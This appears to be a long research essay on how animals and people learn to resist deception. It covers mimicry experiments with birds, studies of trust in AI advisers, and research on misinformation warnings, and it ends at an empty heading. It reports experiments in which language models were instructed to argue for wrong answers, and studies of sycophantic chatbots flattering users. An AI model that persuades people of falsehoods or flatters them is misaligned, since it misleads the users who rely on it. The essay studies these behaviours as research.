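A bird that can't tell two insects apart by sight can still peck one to learn which it is. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* reports that birds tasted and rejected the most prey when 40 or 60 per cent were mimics. The field experiment took place in six parks in Nanning, in southern China, and six in Kyoto, Japan. Each day for four days, the researchers put out 100 mealworms in each park on squares of one colour and 100 on squares of another. All the mealworms on the first colour were harmless. Those on the second contained either bitter quinine or only water. The share of harmless mealworms on the second colour ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20, with a different share in each of a city's six parks. After two hours, the researchers counted the mealworms that birds had punctured, beheaded or partly eaten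 and then left.

In Nanning, birds tasted and left about 11 per cent of the mealworms on the unreliable colour, compared with about 1 per cent on the colour that always meant harmless food. In Kyoto, the figures were about 14 and 5.5 per cent. The birds therefore treated the two colours differently, although individual mealworms looked the same.

The peak at intermediate shares is less certain. Each share was tested in only one park per city, so a difference between parks could look like an effect of the share. In Kyoto, the number of rejections of the always-harmless mealworms also varied between parks. Still, the same peak appeared in two cities with different birds, which would be unlikely by chance.

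The proportion of attacked mealworms that birds then rejected gave a more mixed result. In Kyoto it peaked when a middling share of the mealworms were harmless, but in Nanning it was highest when all were bitter and fell as harmless ones became more common. The Nanning pattern is what we would expect if birds simply dropped whatever tasted bad. The peak in total rejections could then arise without any extra caution, because birds attack more mealworms as the harmless share rises but find fewer of them bitter. The Kyoto results are therefore better evidence that uncertainty itself makes predators check their prey.

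A receiver who can test a signal doesn't need to recognise a fake at a glance, and so can avoid both accepting too many fakes and rejecting too many honest signals. But when deceptive messages are very common, people may reject everything without checking it, and an honest sender then has no way to prove its honesty.

The test can also harm whatever passes it. A bird may behead a bitter mealworm before rejecting it, so the mealworm gains little from being bitter. People can check honest senders with much less harm. When a customer phones a bank to ask whether an email is genuine, the bank loses only some staff time.

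### Learning fine differences

A receiver that can learn to see the difference has less need to check. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) tested how well wild birds can learn to do this. They scanned real flies and wasps, blended the scans by computer and printed the results in colour. Their best imitation, which was three-quarters wasp, looked more like a common wasp to human eyes than any living hoverfly does.

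The researchers fixed the printed insects to the lids of small dishes at feeding stations in a wood in Cambridge, England. Dishes marked with a wasp were empty, while those marked with a fly held a mealworm. Great tits could open the dishes in any order, so the researchers could tell from the order which ones the birds expected to contain food. On the first day, the birds showed no preference, and 47 per cent of the first 15 dishes opened at each station were marked with a fly. After three weeks of training, the figure was 88 per cent.

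Taylor and colleagues then added the blended insects, each marking a dish that contained food. At first, the birds opened the dishes with the least wasp-like insects before those with better imitations. After about ten more days, they opened the dishes with every type of mimic, even the one that was three-quarters wasp, significantly earlier than those with true wasps. They still opened the dishes with the three-quarters mimic later than those with cruder imitations. Across the experiments, the birds distinguished insects more easily by colour and size than by pattern and shape.

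This is strong evidence that experience can improve discrimination, even against mimics better than any in nature. But the birds practised for weeks, learned the right answer every time they opened a lid, and could compare wasps and mimics side by side. They were also free to experiment, because a bad choice wasted little more than time. People who meet deceptive messages seldom have all these advantages.

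The birds did worse in a second experiment. All the new insects were blends of two wasp species or exaggerations of the difference between them, and half the feeding stations had two kinds of unrewarding wasp instead of one. The birds' initially strong preference for the familiar flies weakened over about ten days and settled at a lower level. This happened at both kinds of station, so the second wasp does not explain it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the birds were less motivated to tell the mimics apart because it was hard to do.

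The birds therefore chose less carefully as they gained further practice. They kept some of their skill, since they still left the more wasp-like insects until later, but they used it less. Some other predators, especially crab spiders and mantises, were worse at the task to begin with. A fake that one receiver learns to recognise may still deceive another that sees less well or has less reason to look closely.

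### Shares or numbers

Most of the theory so far has treated the share of deceptive signals as the quantity that matters. Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, argued that predators respond mainly to the absolute number of harmful prey. They simulated 5,000 predators that learned, forgot and had other food to choose from. Each predator keeps an estimate, *E*, of how good an insect with the shared pattern is to eat, on a scale from 0 to 1. After it eats one of true value *X*, the estimate changes as follows:

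new *E* = old *E* + *α* · (*X* − old *E*)

Here *α* is the learning rate. An original is worth 0.2 and a tasty mimic 0.8. If *α* is 0.5, a predator whose estimate *E* is 0.8 lowers it to 0.5 after eating an original. The predator attacks the pattern only if *E* is at least as high as *T*, the return it can expect from other prey. Its memory also fades, so *E* gradually rises back towards 1 until the predator tries the pattern again.

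If other food is plentiful and *T* is 0.8, one original is enough to put the predator off. It then eats neither originals nor mimics until it forgets, so extra mimics can't change its mind. When it tries again, any mimics it eats are only about as good as its usual food, and the next original puts it off once more. The predator therefore attacks one original each time it forgets, however many mimics there are. If *T* is low because other food is scarce, one bad meal may not stop the predator, and each tasty mimic raises its estimate again. Mimics then harm the originals, as the older theory predicts.

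Honma and colleagues also explain why earlier experiments seemed to show that the proportion of mimics matters. Experimenters usually kept the total number of prey constant, so raising the mimics from 20 to 80 in every 100 reduced the originals from 80 to 20. Predators that attacked more might have been responding to the extra mimics or to the missing originals. Honma and colleagues cite an experiment that avoided this problem by keeping the number of originals constant and supplying plenty of other food. In that experiment, adding mimics did not make birds attack either type more often.

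Field evidence from snakes confirms that originals matter, but it can't settle the dispute. The harmless scarlet king snake resembles the venomous coral snake. Scientific American's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics* describes a test in which researchers put out plasticine replicas and looked for bite and scratch marks. Predators attacked about 50 per cent of the ringed replicas in central North Carolina, where coral snakes don't live, and about 6 per cent further south, where they do. Either theory predicts this result, because an area without coral snakes has both fewer originals and a lower share of them.

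Honma and colleagues did not simulate lures, but the same reasoning extends to them, with the mimic now the harmful party. A person who has good alternatives might give up on a type of message after one loss and return to it only when the memory fades. Their caution would depend on how many deceptions they suffer in a year, not on how many honest messages arrive in between. The fangblenny results suggest that both quantities matter, since the mimics' success changed with both the ratio of mimics to wrasse and the density of victims. The share of online images made by AI is therefore a poor guide to how wary people will become without knowing how often each person is deceived and harmed.

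### How far the comparison carries

All these animals learned from their own mistakes, which they noticed almost immediately. A bitten fish feels the bite at once, and a bird tastes quinine or finds an empty dish within seconds. People can learn from some AI deceptions in a similar way. A shopper who pays for goods that never arrive will eventually notice. But a person who believes a fabricated war video usually suffers no harm that would reveal the mistake, and a user may enjoy being flattered. For these deceptions, the animal studies show what people could learn if they got feedback, which they mostly don't.

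In Cambridge, the blended insects also kept the same designs during the ten or so days in which the birds learned to tell them from wasps. Mimics in nature usually change over generations, though some orchids vary from plant to plant and fangblennies can change colour. A scammer using AI can change the wording in an afternoon, so ten days of practice may prepare people for a version that no longer circulates. This part of the comparison fails for most deliberate deception, but it holds better for a fault that stays the same until a developer releases a new version of an assistant.

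A hoverfly that fails to fool a bird may be eaten and leave no more offspring, so failed mimicry directly reduces the number of mimics, whereas a scammer whose email is deleted can send another. Some mimics can also survive without deceiving others. *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* notes that early field observations in Okinawa found the species feeding mainly on the tentacles of tubeworms. It turns to biting fins where such food is scarce. Wariness among other fish would therefore not be enough to starve it, just as wary readers would not ruin a content farm with other sources of income.

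Animal mimics and fake messages both depend on genuine originals. The king snake's resemblance to the coral snake stops protecting it outside the coral snake's range. Similarly, a fake bank message works only while banks send real ones that customers expect to act on. If fakes destroyed that expectation, they would stop working, but by then banks would also be unable to use such messages to get customers to act.

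People have a great advantage over a bird at a feeding station because they can learn from the mistakes of others. Some fish can do this in a limited way. Practical Fishkeeping's *Cleaners perform better in front of an audience* describes an aquarium experiment by Pinto, Oates, Grutter and Bshary on real cleaner wrasse, which sometimes cheat by biting the fish they clean. Fish that were watching tended to avoid cleaners that cheated. When another fish was watching, the fish being cleaned jolted less often, a sign that the wrasse was cheating less.

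The cheating wrasse is more like an AI assistant than the fangblenny is, because both the wrasse and the assistant can give good service as well as bad. The wrasse also suggests how learning could reduce deception without driving customers away. A cleaner that loses business when others see it cheat has reason to become more honest. A company that sells an assistant may do the same if users compare their experiences, but an anonymous account that posts fabricated videos has no reputation to protect.

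People can warn others who are much further away than a bystander fish can see, and the warning can reach them before any deception does. People can also check with a third party, as the customer who phones the bank does. The bank's answer does not depend on how closely the email imitates a real one, so checking can work even when the message contains no clue.

As with the rice vendor, a warning preserves trust in honest sources only if it identifies the deceiver. A general warning that AI can fake any picture doesn't do this, so a reader who takes it seriously can only become more suspicious of all pictures, including genuine ones.

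## Whether people find out that an AI output misled them

The great tits in Cambridge learned whether they had chosen well as soon as they lifted a lid, but someone who asks an AI assistant why a treaty collapsed gets a fluent answer and usually sees nothing afterwards to show whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such feedback matters in four experiments where the researchers controlled how often advisers were right.

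### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. Each question had two possible answers, and students in a trial run got 47 per cent right, about the same as guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI. The researchers had instructed it to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether true or false. They told participants only that they would talk to an adviser who might not always be correct.

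The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one half the time, and an unhelpful one never. All three agreed with the participant's original answer in two conversations and disagreed in two, so participants could not judge an adviser by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

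The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one that the participant had been very unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The adviser's task was also harder, because the fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many participants switched after a conversation.

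| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's view of the fifth question | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Sure and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | Sure and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants who got feedback relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, the unhelpful adviser did slightly better than the helpful one, though that gap could easily be due to chance.

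Most participants believed the adviser from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and trust it more as it proved itself. Only evidence of mistakes reduced their reliance. In Experiment 1, when the unhelpful adviser disagreed with participants, 56 per cent of them switched to its answer in the first conversation and 35 per cent in the fourth. On the fifth question, 61 per cent still followed the adviser after seeing it fail four times. Participants were unsure enough on this question that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

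The same participants said afterwards that they would be unlikely to follow this adviser in real life, and rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. Surveys of trust in AI could therefore show a healthy scepticism that has little effect on what people do.

### What people learned about the adviser

Feedback changed how much participants believed an adviser, but it did not help them tell its good answers from its bad ones. On the fifth question of Experiment 1, the adviser was right for about half of the participants and wrong for the rest. It persuaded 76 per cent when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' accuracy on that question was 51 per cent before the conversation and 47 per cent after it.

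Participants became more reluctant to accept what one source told them, but no better at telling when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, they raised their threshold without improving their discrimination. Greater reluctance works well against an adviser that is always wrong, but less well against an assistant that is usually right.

The 67 per cent in the table who switched all gave up a correct answer, because in Experiment 3 the adviser was wrong about the fifth question whatever its record. These participants had watched it give four right answers. Only 38 per cent switched when the adviser had the same record but participants had received no feedback. Jones and colleagues did not plan a test of that comparison, and in Experiment 2 a helpful adviser did nearly as well without feedback as in Experiment 1 with it. But mimicry theory predicts the same pattern, because a rare mimic gains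 most when nearly everything that looks like it is honest. Feedback about a mostly accurate assistant makes people more likely to believe its occasional falsehoods.

People could resist falsehoods to some extent when they felt they knew the answer. Across all four experiments, when participants began 90 per cent confident, an AI adviser was about 17 percentage points less persuasive arguing for a falsehood than for a truth. When they began 50 per cent confident, the difference was only about 1 point. But confidence was a poor guide on these questions, since 45 per cent of answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People also tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know.

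Noticing a falsehood did not by itself make participants wary of its source. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback accepted 81 per cent of true answers that contradicted their own and 48 per cent of false ones, so they were evidently rejecting some bad arguments. Yet on the fifth question they relied on the unhelpful adviser as much as on the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, a user can catch an assistant's individual mistakes and still fully trust its next answer.

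### Machines compared with people

About half of the students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line recommendation from "The LLM Assistant", with no conversation. With feedback, 25 per cent switched after a helpful record and 6 per cent after an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. Feedback therefore affected responses to bare recommendations too, but conversation was much more persuasive. In conversation, an unhelpful adviser still persuaded 21 per cent of participants after feedback had revealed its errors.

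Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones among US adults recruited online. The AI adviser was GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and the human advisers were other participants given the same instructions. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI adviser in 83 per cent of conversations and with the human one in 65 per cent. When the first conversation began with a disagreement, the AI persuaded the participant 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser did so 50 per cent of the time, so the AI's advantage didn't depend on a track record. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often.

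On the fifth question, 90 per cent of people switched to the answer of an AI adviser that had been right all four times before, against 55 per cent for one that had been right only twice. This is the most encouraging evidence that people learn to rely less on an AI that makes mistakes. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, too close to show an effect, perhaps because they explained even correct answers too badly to benefit from a good record.

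Human advisers were also less persuasive when they argued for a falsehood, which protected the people they advised. They persuaded 33 per cent of people, compared with 65 per cent when they argued for the truth. For AI advisers, the figures were 63 and 78 per cent. The experiment was too small to establish that the two gaps differ. But people may be used to arguments that get noticeably worse when the speaker is wrong, and an AI adviser may give them less of that clue.

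Each participant in these experiments had five conversations in one sitting, and the conversations in Experiment 1 averaged little more than a minute. Nobody earned anything for being right. The comparison between feedback and no feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, because everyone who took advice in Experiment 4 got feedback. Months of use would give people more chances to notice errors, and they might think harder if their health or savings were at stake.

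In other ways the feedback was better than people usually get, because it was immediate, indisputable, and available even to those who had rejected the advice. The unhelpful adviser's errors were also hard to miss. By contrast, if an assistant is wrong once in 20 answers, about 77 per cent of users would see no error in their first five questions. Even with perfect feedback, most users would then learn only that the assistant is reliable.

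### Forty answers, thirty of them wrong

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 participants a longer series of 40 questions, each with an AI system's answer and an explanation, and asked them to rate their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The procedure did not include telling participants the right answers, so they had to notice errors themselves.

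Although the source was wrong three times out of four, participants' average trust fell only from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end. They trusted right answers about 0.4 points more than wrong ones, but whether the previous answer had been right did not affect how they rated the next. Their general opinion of AI also changed little. About 10 per cent moved from somewhat trusting AI to neutral, and about 11 per cent moved the other way.

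Fan and colleagues also found that the more wrong answers in a row they counted as detected, the further participants' trust fell. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because they counted an answer as detected whenever someone gave it a trust score of 3 or less. People who give several low scores in a row are likely to give another, whether or not they have learned anything.

Participants who said they had relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59). Those who relied on their own knowledge distinguished them better (4.47 against 5.76), but they gave only about a fifth of the ratings of wrong answers. On questions about biology, medicine and health, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones (5.10 against 4.76), so users may be least able to correct themselves in a field where mistakes can do serious harm.

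### Learning to recognise AI writing

Much research on whether people can adapt tests whether they can tell that AI wrote a text, not whether they find out that it misled them. Untrained readers mostly can't tell. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was between 50 and 52 per cent, and an earlier study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent.

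People learn to detect AI-generated text better when they get feedback after every attempt. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages. Each pair contained two continuations of the same source text, one by the human author and one by GPT-4o. Participants who learned after each pair whether they had chosen correctly got 65.1 per cent right, compared with 55.4 per cent for those who had to wait until the end. Only the group with immediate feedback improved during the session.

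The group without feedback also made the most errors when it felt most certain. Its members tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, and a few were consistently wrong, apparently because they stuck to a mistaken rule. Feedback let people drop such rules, but the gain in skill was modest. The scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.2 without, both well below the value of 1 used for a poor discriminator in the theoretical example. Seeing the passages side by side probably made the task easier.

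A much smaller study suggests that practice may greatly improve detection. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to judge whether articles were written by humans or AI. On the first 60 articles, the five who often used AI for writing caught about 93 per cent of the AI articles and mistook 3 or 4 per cent of the human ones for AI, a d′ just over 3. The four who never used it for writing caught 57 per cent and mistook 52 per cent, a d′ of about 0.1, yet they were nearly as confident as the frequent users. The majority verdict of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

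The researchers gave no feedback during this test, but the frequent users had probably had plenty before it. People who edit a chatbot's drafts know which sentences the machine wrote, so they regularly see correctly labelled examples. Most people who see AI text in a news feed or an inbox get no such labels. The result may also overstate how well frequent users do in general, because Russell and colleagues found one outstanding judge and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. One of the five had learned the habits of particular systems, and caught 87 per cent of the articles in the first batch but later only 17 per cent of those from a newer model.

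Labelled examples have also helped people tell AI-made images from real photographs. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 American intelligence analysts half an hour of instruction with 50 AI-made images and seven real photographs. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent, mainly because the analysts recognised more real photographs as real. They did not become more suspicious, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the group was so small.

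The evidence that people learn from exposure without any labels is much weaker. In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl collected 918 ratings of news items from 154 people and reported that participants seemed to get better at detecting AI text early in a session. But their average rating had only drifted towards "human-written", which is an improvement only if the later items were more often written by humans, and the paper reports no test of the trend. Their follow-up, *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, when tired participants increasingly called everything fake. Machines had written about 98 per cent of those items, so a participant could have scored better just by suspecting machines more often. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people rating at least five items each would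 have produced more than 5,000 judgments, but it reports 2,318.

Even a reader who could always recognise AI writing would not know from that whether a statement was true, because AI systems and people can both write true or false statements. In Experiment 4 of Jones and colleagues, 94 per cent of those who had talked to the AI adviser said afterwards that it was an AI, yet it had persuaded most of them. Someone who opens an AI assistant already knows that an AI wrote the answer. Recognising AI origin helps most with fabricated photographs and videos, because a picture is good evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it.

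### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Repeated exposure to a falsehood can make it more convincing, because statements people have seen before seem truer to them than new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In reviewing earlier research, Kamali and colleagues note that a single previous exposure to false content is enough to raise its perceived accuracy. They also note that misinformation often still influences people who have accepted a correction, and that searching online to check a false story can make it more believable.

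This works against negative frequency dependence, because a false claim that feels more trustworthy with each repetition can succeed more often as it spreads. Repetition helps true claims too, so the balance depends on which people see more often. The effect applies to repeated claims rather than to deception in general. AI makes it easy to produce both a hundred different fake videos and a hundred posts that reword the same false claim. The videos may teach a viewer to be careful with videos, while the posts may persuade the viewer that the claim is true.

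People often like flattery, which gives them a different reason not to learn. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than less flattering ones and considered the flattering system more capable and more moral. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, an adviser that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to win agreement, but the researchers had not assigned flattery at random, so they could not show that it was the cause.

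Many people prefer a flattering chatbot even when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to three chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose which to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, which suggests they wanted something other than accuracy.

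A more recent experiment suggests that users penalise frankness more than they reward extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed everyday matters with an ordinary assistant, one of two flattering versions or an "objective" one. They rated their trust in the objective assistant at 3.73 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one, and the gap in satisfaction was similar. Ratings of the flattering versions did not differ clearly from those of the ordinary one. The objective assistant was also more likely to leave people less confident in their opinions, which may partly explain its lower ratings. A frank assistant can thus lose trust for behaviour that a user who wanted the truth should value. This matters beyond the conversation because developers train AI models partly on human approval.

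Some evidence points the other way. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people easily recognise a strongly flattering chatbot, and that they tend to trust a chatbot less if they find it obsequious. But it found almost no link between trust and uncritical agreement, which is the part of flattery that leaves people with false beliefs. Users seem to object more to grovelling than to being wrongly told they are right.

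Noticing flattery also does not necessarily weaken its effect. The title of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) states that study's finding. Lost trust seems to be a rare complaint, even among people who talk about the problem online. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions of ChatGPT's flattery and found that about 1.3 per cent reported a problem with trust. One user wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Self-limitation depends on users reaching that conclusion, but few others in the discussions expressed it.

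### How soon the truth comes out

Jones and colleagues point out that real feedback may come late, depend on many causes or never come. Everyday uses of AI differ widely in this respect.

| AI output | What could reveal a falsehood | When |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | The program crashes or fails a test | Seconds to days |
| A fraudulent shop or investment | Goods or money never arrive | Days to months |
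| Medical or dietary advice | Health changes, which may have other causes | Days to years |
| Career or business advice | An outcome that also depends on luck and other people | Months to years |
| Praise for a poor piece of writing | A frank reader or a rejection | Weeks, or never |
| A historical claim or a fabricated news video | A correction, if the person sees it | Often never |

Code comes closest to the experiments' feedback condition. A programmer who runs a faulty function gets an error message, knows which lines caused it and can try again within a minute. Programmers should therefore learn fairly quickly which tasks an assistant handles badly. But they get this feedback only when a fault causes a visible failure. Code with a security hole can pass every test and run for years before anyone exploits it.

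Fraud gives its victims clear feedback, but only after they have lost money. Someone who loses their savings to a cloned voice knows for certain that they were deceived, and will probably be more careful afterwards. Few people go through this often enough to learn from repetition. Employers try to give their staff this practice without the losses by sending them harmless imitation phishing emails.

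People can draw false conclusions about an assistant's advice from what happens after they follow it. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells someone with a cold that they need a particular supplement. The person takes it, recovers within a week as they would have anyway, and concludes that the assistant was right. An applicant may also blame an assistant's sound suggestions for a rejection that had nothing to do with them. More experience of this kind would not bring people's trust closer to the assistant's real accuracy.

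People may never find out that an AI output misled them about a historical claim, political news or how to handle a quarrel. For these uses, the best available forecast, based on Experiments 2 and 3, is that an assistant can keep being wrong without losing its influence.

The same person often uses one assistant for all these purposes. A programmer might get working code from it all morning and ask it about a drug interaction in the afternoon. The programmer's trust in the medical answer comes from the assistant's success with code, where errors would have been visible. Jones and colleagues did not test whether trust carries over between topics. If it does, good feedback in one area could make people easier to mislead in areas where they get none.

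## Whether warnings sharpen judgement or spread doubt

People who seldom find out that an AI output misled them can still learn about deception from the warnings of schools, newspapers, fact-checkers and platforms. Psychologists have tested such warnings mainly on news stories. They disagree about whether warnings teach people to tell true stories from false ones or only make them believe everything less.

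### Why counting rejected falsehoods misleads

Suppose a reader judges 100 true stories and 100 false ones. Researchers call it a hit when the reader believes a true story and a false alarm when the reader believes a false one. The invented figures below compare the reader's results before any help, after a general warning that the internet is full of fakes, and after training that works.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | False stories rejected | d′ | *c* |
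|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 40 | 60 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| After a general warning | 60 | 20 | 80 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| After effective training | 80 | 20 | 80 | 1.7 | 0 |

Anyone who counts only the rejected falsehoods will conclude that the warning worked as well as the training. But the warned reader has also stopped believing 20 true stories. The last two columns separate the two cases:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

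*c* = −½ · [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is −0.84. Discrimination, d′, grows as the two rates move apart. The other measure, *c*, is positive when the reader leans towards disbelief and negative when the reader leans towards belief. The warning raised the reader's threshold, so it increased *c* and left d′ unchanged.

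Large reviews can also fail to show whether people are judging better or just doubting more. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pooled 40 studies of prebunking (preparing people for falsehoods before they meet them). Across 85,373 participants, the interventions lowered the perceived credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and people's willingness to share it by 0.23. Both outcomes concern only misleading content, so the results would look the same if participants had come to doubt everything.

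Asking about true stories too and subtracting one average from the other only partly solves the problem. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, point out that a change of threshold alone can reduce false alarms by more than it reduces hits. For example, a trusting reader with a d′ of 1.1 might believe 95 of 100 true stories and 71 of 100 false ones. If that reader becomes stricter and believes 80 true stories and 40 false ones, the gap grows from 24 stories to 40, although d′ is still 1.1.

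### How people judge news without a warning

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 results from 67 articles in which 194,438 people in 40 countries judged the accuracy of true and false news. It included only participants who had received no warning or training, so its results provide a baseline for judging whether warnings help.

On average, these people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen true story would be rated higher than a randomly chosen false one about 79 per cent of the time. True news was rated higher in 298 of the 303 results.

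Participants also leaned slightly towards doubt, with errors on true news 0.32 standard deviations larger than those on false news. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), they rated false stories 0.36 on average, which is 0.36 too high, and true stories 0.60, which is 0.40 too low. Where Pfänder and Altay had data on individuals, about 80 per cent of people rated true news above false news, and 59 per cent leaned towards doubt.

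These readers did much better than the people in the last section who tried to tell AI writing from human writing and scored close to chance. Their task was different, since a news reader can consider whether a claim is plausible, and false news tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true news. These clues are available whether a person or a machine wrote the story, and two of the pooled studies used AI to write false news. But a fabricated report of something ordinary, such as a delayed train or a routine bank notice, gives the reader little reason for suspicion.

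Pfänder and Altay warn that their results depend on which falsehoods researchers choose. Nearly all the studies took false stories from fact-checking sites, and fact-checkers may pick claims that are unusually easy to doubt. Three papers collected headlines as news outlets published them and had people judge them shortly afterwards. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing the headlines. A new AI-made video is more like these fresh headlines than like an already debunked rumour, so the public may be less sceptical of new fakes than the overall average suggests.

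The baseline also shows that doubt can depend on things other than the evidence. Participants were more sceptical of news that favoured the other political side, but no worse at telling true from false within it. They also doubted headlines more when a picture accompanied them, as in a social media post. A person's threshold for believing a message can therefore vary with the kind of message, and a warning may raise it most where it is already high.

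### Warnings that lower belief in the truth

In autumn 2022, researchers tested three common responses to misinformation on 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Each group's posts contained either fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage about misinformation. The researchers wrote two versions of each, one typical of current practice and one meant to cause less distrust. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale. The table shows how the American groups' ratings differed from the control group's, in points on that scale.

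| What participants saw | Belief in false claims | Doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | no clear change | +0.10 |
| Coverage of misinformation as a threat | −0.14 | +0.13 |
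| Coverage adding that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | +0.13 |

Fact-checks did best. They reduced belief in false claims about three times as much as belief in true ones, and were the only treatment that clearly widened the gap between the two. News coverage of the danger of misinformation lowered belief in false and true claims by almost the same amount, so readers became more suspicious without becoming noticeably better at telling them apart.

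The results in Poland were worse. Only the fact-checks clearly reduced belief in false claims, by 0.21 and 0.29 points, while four of the six treatments increased doubt about true claims by 0.13 to 0.16 points. Coverage of the threat without context made participants worse at telling true claims from false ones. In Hong Kong no treatment had a clear effect, perhaps because the participants there were younger and more used to such messages. The versions designed to cause less distrust did no better than the usual ones, though more than a third of participants failed a question checking whether they had taken in what they saw.

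When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both the benefit and the extra doubt had disappeared. General trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions had hardly changed even at the start. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the two posts did lasting damage.

*Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect* (2023) describes a similar experiment with 1,305 Americans. One group read an article warning that misinformation was spreading fast and threatening the information environment. A control group read about the restoration of a painting. Both groups then rated the credibility of four true headlines on a scale from 0 to 100. The warning lowered the ratings. Because the experiment included no false headlines, it can't show whether the warning also protected people from believing false ones.

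Another group read a message that misinformation can do harm but makes up only a small part of what people see, so they should not lose trust in all news. This group rated the headlines about the same as the control group did, and higher than the group that had read the warning. A warning that also says how rare misinformation is may do less harm than one that mentions only the danger, although the reassuring version tested in the three-country experiment showed no such advantage.

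Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an earlier experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020), in which a general warning about misleading information on social media also lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

How much this matters depends on how common falsehoods are. Research from 2019 and 2020, before generative AI was widely available, estimated that false information made up less than 1 per cent of people's news diets. Suppose the reader in the first table sees 1,000 stories, ten of them false. The general warning would stop the reader from believing two false stories but make them reject 198 more true ones. If half of the stories were false, the same warning would prevent 100 false beliefs and make the reader reject 100 more true stories. The threshold formula from mimicry theory also implies that people should be stricter when deception is more common. A warning that does more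 harm than good today could therefore become worthwhile if AI output makes falsehoods much more common. But people would still be better off with the training in the table, which prevents as many false beliefs without making them reject more true stories.

### The dispute over inoculation

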